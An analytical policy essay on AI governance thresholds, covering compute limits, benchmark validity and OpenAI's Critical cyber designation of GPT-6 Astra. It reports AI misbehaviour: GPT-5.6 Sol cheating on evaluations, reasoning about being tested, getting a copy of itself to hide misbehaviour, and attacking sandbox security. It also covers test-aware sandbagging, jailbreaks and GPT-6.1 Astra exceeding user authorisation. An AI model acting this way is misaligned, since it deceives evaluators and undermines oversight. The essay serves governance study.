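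The latest count that names individual models is Epoch AI's list of 33 above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule out 22 more. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher. Starting from 33 in mid-2025, developers would need to add 20 models a year to reach the low end of Kumar and Manning's range and 78 a year to reach the high end. The list grew by about 14 models a year after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. That would fit the forecast, but nobody has yet published a count that could confirm it.

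Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar results using a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and the length of runs, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been in the past. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give roughly 110 to 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But Epoch AI's alternative scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models for the start of 2027 alone. It also counts only notable models and treats versions built on the same training run as one, so a regulator that counted every version separately would have far more to supervise.

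The AI Office could probably examine a dozen models closely each year, but it would struggle with 78. One remedy is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

That number is steady only if developers stay about as concentrated as they are now. Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 has 11 notable models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, but its conservative scenario has 3 and its aggressive one has 56. A relative rule also makes a developer's duties depend on its competitors' training runs, which it may not know about. Grok 3's release in February 2025 would have raised the cutoff to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month,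 and Epoch AI's central estimate of its training compute is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule might therefore have exempted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest time horizon in METR's original study, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the model could have been above the cutoff.

### Efficiency moves capability below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better model designs, better data and better training methods. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C₀ today will need

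C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, so three years have now passed. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then.

| Date | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| December 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
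| December 2026 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, a model as capable as the best models of 2023 would no longer meet even the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model, which is 10²³ FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, images or video.

Both rates are plausible. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in January 2025. Sixfold is slightly above the paper's range, but its data end in 2023, and efficiency may be improving faster if AI has since begun to speed up AI research. The paper also measured how well models predict text, and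 the compute needed for a dangerous skill might fall at a different rate.

This makes "updating" the threshold ambiguous. The Commission would have to lower it every year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to keep covering only the frontier. The Act gives some support to both. It names algorithmic improvements as a reason for amendment, and these reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which favours a lower threshold. But it also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a higher one.

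Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger. If the main worry is new abilities, it should rise with the frontier. But a specific ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, doesn't become safer because newer models can do more. If that ability first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it fell threefold each year, developers could do so below California's threshold after about two years and below the EU's after about four. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, it would take roughly 15 months and two and a half years. Models with the ability would fall below a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run much sooner. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold in a year while the compute needed for the ability falls to a third, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of nearly 14.

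### Reasoning, distillation and fine-tuning

Training compute also doesn't account for how a model is used. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering, so their performance depends partly on how much compute the user lets them use at run time. Users can also let a model try many times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, 60 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This only helps if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is often easy in hacking, for instance.

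Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses enough compute at run time. This hundredfold saving is illustrative, not measured, and it wouldn't apply to every task. Still, Epoch AI doesn't estimate reasoning models' training compute from their benchmark scores, because it thinks the usual relationship between the two may not hold for these models.

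Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability without repeating its training run. The EU counts compute used to generate training data towards the total, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose if the larger version met the test. New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act it originally passed, which had a separate test for models distilled from frontier ones. But a developer that collects answers from somebody else's model may never learn how much compute went into that model.

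Training compute can already be a poor guide to the ability of small reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini is small enough that its training probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the tests the Centre for Future Generations considered, o4-mini still seemed to do better at machine-learning research than Claude 3.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can add a skill or remove a safeguard with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold spares thousands of small firms from legal duties, but it also exempts someone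 who uses little compute to remove the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights.

Regulators could also try to supervise run-time compute. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models and found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. Cloud companies could, for example, check the identity of heavy users. None of the 20 would be adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models, and watching individual requests raises privacy problems that counting training runs doesn't. Miotti and Aguirre propose limiting both training and the processing speed of computing clusters. The speed limits would apply whether a cluster was training or running a model, but they would require far more intrusive control of hardware than any existing law does.

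### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made many of these objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A fixed number based on today's models is therefore a poor predictor of where danger will appear. If governments use thresholds anyway, she wants them to adjust them as the field changes and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

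In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use of compute as a first filter, the same role Koessler and colleagues gave it. They argue that regulators can apply a compute threshold early and cheaply, and that most small developers will never come near it.

Hooker's evidence is a strong objection to treating everything below the threshold as safe, but a much weaker one to using the threshold as a filter, because many false alarms are acceptable if the next step is inexpensive. The cost-loss rule also supports requiring developers to notify a regulator and hand over test results even when the chance of danger is small, since this costs them little. Refusing a licence requires evidence about the particular model, because it could waste a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

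A filter still has to catch the dangerous models, and Heim and Koessler's defence is weakest for small models that get their ability from distillation or long reasoning. The EU can partly address this by designating models below 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission has to find those models without a notification and test them well enough to justify the decision. The three American states' compute tests exclude any model below 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable it is.

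## Do capability tests measure what a decision needs to know?

To designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission needs evidence about what the model can do. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the same evidence. Both will mostly rely on test scores, which are useful only if they accurately indicate the danger in question.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. An official who bases a decision on a test score has to infer four things. The first is that the score is correct, meaning that good answers pass and bad ones fail. The second is that the score reflects a capability rather than a trick or the tester's setup. The third is that the capability carries over from the test to real conditions, and the fourth is that having it changes the risk. If each inference had an independent 80 percent chance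 of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 41 percent.

### Faulty problems and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real repairs to open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of what is wrong, then writes a repair without seeing the tests that will check it. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, which is more quality control than most benchmarks receive.

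By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, one test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description.

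The 82 faulty problems make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If models could solve them only with inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 percent. The forecasts of 85 percent in AI 2027 and 88 percent in the separate survey may therefore have been above what a perfect programmer could achieve. A regulator that planned to act at a score of 85 percent could have waited indefinitely while models became more capable.

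Some models passed faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question systems from OpenAI and two other developers. All of them could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a problem's identification code. These models had seen test material during training, which is called contamination. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months.

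Faulty tests that reject good work can cause a miss, while contamination can cause a false alarm. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. OpenAI's audit focused on problems that were difficult for its model, so it would mostly have overlooked tests that let bad work pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later withdrew that advice too. The best models' score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher reviewed those and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also examined each suspect task, and their judgements put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent.

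The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, but a model that scores 80.3 percent has passed about 587, so at least 105 of its passes must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete repair. Models could also find answers in the material supplied with the tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

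These faults also occur in mathematics tests. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share with errors at 42 percent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, it corrected 12 and removed 7. If each of those 19 errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent on that tier.

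### Cheating and harnesses

Even when every problem is sound, testers have to decide what counts as solving it. METR (2026) had to make this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

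METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes. The table compares the results with the 160-hour danger level from the earlier lead-time example and with the 16-hour trigger for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Above the 16-hour trigger? | Above the 160-hour danger level? |
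|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes |

The same model on the same tasks could therefore be judged too weak to require a response, strong enough to start one, or already past the danger level. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest figure with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and notes that the highest is almost seven working weeks.

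None of the three treatments is right for every decision. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking has reason to care about some of the cheating, because attackers also find and exploit flaws in computer systems. But extracting the answer to a task that would take a person a month does not show that a model can do a month of work. Discarding attempts that involve cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

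METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be correct, but the time horizon did not establish it. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

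The software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score as much as the scoring method does. The harness gives the model its task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The model would therefore reach a trigger set at 80 percent only with the second harness.

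OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains where such a gap can come from. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra, which scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's memory features and reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort without those features.

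ARC Prize now reports both results because they have different uses. The standard harness tests every developer's model in the same way, so users can rank models or follow progress over time. The other result shows what a model can do with the tools its developer supplies. A regulator making decisions about misuse should want the highest score that a real attacker could obtain, because attackers can choose their harness too.

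People can easily mix up the two results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness. That is still about eight times Sol's score, but much of the apparent jump to near perfection came from a change in the test.

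Harnesses sometimes matter less than this. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software in January, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Both changes were within the margins of error, but they could still move a model across a nearby threshold.

The time horizon also depends on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

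The tenfold increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 fell mostly within the flat region, so the gain in ability was probably smaller than it appears. Later growth is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it took place above 30 minutes. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as testers add longer tasks.

### From the test suite to real work

The longest tasks matter most for current models, but they have the least evidence behind them. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people needed for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. By February, METR (2026) considered even this enlarged suite nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates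 too. The reported horizon of a work week therefore probably depends heavily on people's estimates of how long the work would take.

Those guesses can matter more than the published margins of error suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

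This makes METR's series better evidence of how fast the horizon is growing than of its level on any given day. A forecaster mainly needs the growth rate, but a fixed threshold depends on the level. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 2.3-fold error in the level shifts the estimated date when a model crosses the threshold by almost five months. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

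A model's reliability also limits what it can do outside a test. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58 in the logistic formula for the time horizon. By extrapolation, the model's 90 percent horizon would be about 7 minutes and its 95 percent horizon about 2 minutes if the same curve held at higher success rates. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones. For example, if 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 99 percent.

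A user who can try again might not mind a low success rate, but repeated attempts help less than the 50 percent figure suggests. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's measured horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker's chances depend on which of these groups contains the task they need, and a regulator cannot learn that from an average success rate.

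METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points to a 16-point "messiness" scale in METR's original study. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can mark the results, whereas much real work depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Naam finds a similar gap between benchmarks and everyday work at Google as well as OpenAI.

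METR bases its human completion times on skilled contractors who are new to each task. An employee who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so a model with a two-hour horizon may match much less than two hours of that employee's work. An attacker or a regulator might be dealing with familiar or unfamiliar work, and would need to know which the test resembles.

Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. An artificial company name, an oddly convenient file or a task with an obvious scoring rule can reveal the test. A model that detects the test might avoid behaviour it would show elsewhere, or deliberately perform badly on a dangerous skill. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of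 misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if a future model showed much less of it, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a safe model has a 95 percent chance of passing a behaviour test, and a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test has a 30 percent chance. A safe model is then about 3 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If the dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.06, and a pass gives the regulator almost no evidence of safety. METR thinks outsiders cannot settle this through ordinary testing before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

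### From ability to harm

A model can have a dangerous ability in real conditions and still add little to the risk. People who would misuse it might already have access to the same help elsewhere, or might fail for reasons that advice cannot fix. The best way to find out how much the model helps is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve.

Hong and colleagues did this for laboratory biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted practical tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic material. The main measure was how many completed the whole sequence of tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) did in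 the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

These models did well on biology benchmarks, so an official who relied on the benchmarks would have expected a larger effect. But the trial doesn't show that the effect was zero. A simple calculation from the two groups gives a 95 percent interval for the difference that runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. The AI group also had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a moderate handicap to more than a doubling.

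That range is too wide for many safety decisions. In the earlier biological example, the limit on how much a model could add to an attacker's chance of success was 0.1 percentage points without safeguards and 10 with them. A trial would need about 160 people in each group, twice as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point rise from the internet group's 6.6 percent. Detecting a 0.1-point rise would take almost a million in each. Regulators that want a limit this low cannot expect a trial to show directly that a model meets it, and will have to combine smaller experiments with assumptions about the remaining steps.

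The trial ran from June to August 2025, so even if the models of that period gave novices no help at all, the result would not cover the models of late 2026. The time horizons that METR measures have reportedly grown more than tenfold since GPT-5, which OpenAI released at the end of the trial. METR's tasks mostly concern software, and performance in biology may have improved more slowly, but it would be a mistake to assume that it has not improved at all. Newer models might give better advice, and people may also have become better at using them. The trial is most useful as a warning against inferring laboratory skill directly from a benchmark score, and as a design that others can repeat.

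Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, have tried to estimate the missing link between test results and real cyberattacks by asking experts. In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and asked them for probabilities that could be used in a model of real attacks. Barrett, Murray and colleagues followed with a larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which covers nine types of attack.

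For each type, the team divides the attack into steps and estimates the risk without AI. Experts then estimate how a model with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. The human experts work through a Delphi study, in which participants make estimates, see the group's reasoning and revise. The team also had language models simulate experts. It then combined the individual estimates in a simulation that draws repeatedly from the range of answers. In simplified form, the quantity of interest is

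expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make four attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If experts think that a model with a certain benchmark score would add 20 attackers, increase each attacker's attempts to five a year, and raise the success rate to 8 percent, the expected harm rises to $48 million a year. An official can compare the extra $28 million with the cost of a precaution, but couldn't make that comparison with the benchmark score alone.

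Experts' disagreements can grow quickly in such a calculation. If two experts typically differ by a factor of two on each of the four quantities, and their differences are unrelated, their answers will typically differ by a factor of about four. If one is consistently more worried than the other, the factor will be 16. The simulation keeps this spread in the result, which is better than reporting an average that no expert holds. A government can then see whether its decision would be the same across the range, and which of the four quantities deserves more research.

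The main objection is that nobody can yet check these experts' estimates, because most of the attacks they consider haven't happened. Agreement after a Delphi discussion may only mean that the experts share assumptions. A faulty benchmark would mislead even careful experts, because it would give them a wrong description of the model. But SaferAI's method, like other written risk models, keeps the assumptions separate, so others can replace one number when a trial or a real attack supplies better evidence.

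### Reporting a result for a decision

A useful report would begin with the decision, for example whether to let the public use a model that might help novices carry out cyberattacks. It would then state the share of faulty tasks and how much the score changes without them. It would give results under each defensible way of counting cheating, and with the strongest harness that a likely attacker could obtain. It would also give the number of long tasks, how many had measured human completion times, and any signs that the model recognised the tests. It would estimate how much the model adds to what people can already do, with a range wide enough to cover serious disagreement between experts.

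The regulator could also ask for the probability that the model is above the threshold, instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's best estimate of the time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is below a threshold of 16 hours. But the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, and treating it as a rough probability distribution gives about a 30 percent chance that the true horizon is above the threshold. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the chance is about 96 percent.

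Under the cost-loss rule, an official whose precaution costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent should act in both cases, so she doesn't need to settle how to score the cheating. If the precaution costs two-fifths, she should wait in the first case and act in the second. She would then have good reason to pay for a closer look at the attempts in which Sol cheated, or for new tasks on which it couldn't cheat.

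## How have capability thresholds worked in release decisions?

In August 2026, OpenAI could not tell from its tests whether an unreleased model, Astra, had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability, and it tightened its controls before it knew. It had declared the threshold crossed by the time it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The declaration affected who could use the model's hacking skills but did not prevent its release.

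### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

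Under the cyber definitions, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many important, well-defended systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

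These definitions contain no numbers, and the boundary between them is blurred. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described High models as ones that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions. That is close to the Critical definition, which differs in how many systems the model can break into, how severe the flaws are and how much a person helps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warned that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work.

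OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for its automated tests in advance, called indicative thresholds. Meeting one suggests that a model may have reached a capability level, but doesn't settle the question. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

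### From High to Critical in seven months

The first warning came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI announced that it would plan as though every new model could reach the High threshold. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and activated the safeguards for that level. OpenAI said in the model's system card, the safety report published with a release, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

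OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its Critical threshold six months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it reported that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

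The threshold explains only part of OpenAI's slowdown. In July, agents running a hacking test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the break-in alone.

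*Path to Astra* also contains the definite Critical designation, dated 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in Google's V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it used another it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days during the testing.

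The strongest evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that the browser build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

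Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A strict reader of the framework could have concluded that Astra was not yet Critical. The detailed trials that OpenAI describes cover only one browser and one operating system, too few to count as "many", and Irregular's results leave it unclear how hardened a target has to be. OpenAI repeated the full definition when it announced its decision, but its summary of Astra's capabilities mentioned only "many well-protected systems" and not the severity of the flaws. OpenAI seems to have read its own definition loosely, erring toward caution. A less cautious company could have used an equally loose reading to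 release Astra as a High model.

### The halt that became a partial pause

Under the framework, OpenAI's response to a Critical model is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Yet on 18 August, when Astra was possibly Critical already, OpenAI was still promising to revise it. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the training run it had held back, a large one for a future version of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical.

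OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt lasts only until suitable standards exist, and that the controls it introduced in August were those standards. The wording permits this reading because it requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's own staff judge whether they do. But a trigger is supposed to settle the response before the company is under pressure, and OpenAI worked out much of its response in the 27 days between its first warning and the release.

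### Who got which functions

The release came in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. The lasting restriction was on particular tasks. OpenAI trained the standard version to refuse advanced hacking work and put automated filters behind it. Vetted security professionals could apply for a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI opened first to a small group of testers. The system card gives the share of tasks that each version completed:

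| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

An ordinary user therefore got slightly less help with exploits from Astra than from its weaker predecessor. The user's level of access mattered far more than the choice of model. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary advanced hacking tasks.

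This arrangement works only as well as its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. An attacker who can keep trying could still get through with a failure rate of 8.5 percent, so much depends on the filters and account checks. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and then worked to block them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

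Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate users' long tasks and even work unrelated to security. Still, the safeguards are much less disruptive than withholding the model. Under the cost-loss rule, a less disruptive precaution can be justified by weaker evidence, which helps to explain why OpenAI could be cautious about the designation.

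### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped its next release for a different reason. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor was already classed as Critical, so a further gain in capability can't explain why OpenAI released that model but held back its successor. The difference was in how the models behaved. Before its release, the earlier Astra was given a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. It never tried to, while Sol tried in 56 percent of runs. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra appeared less than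 three weeks later.

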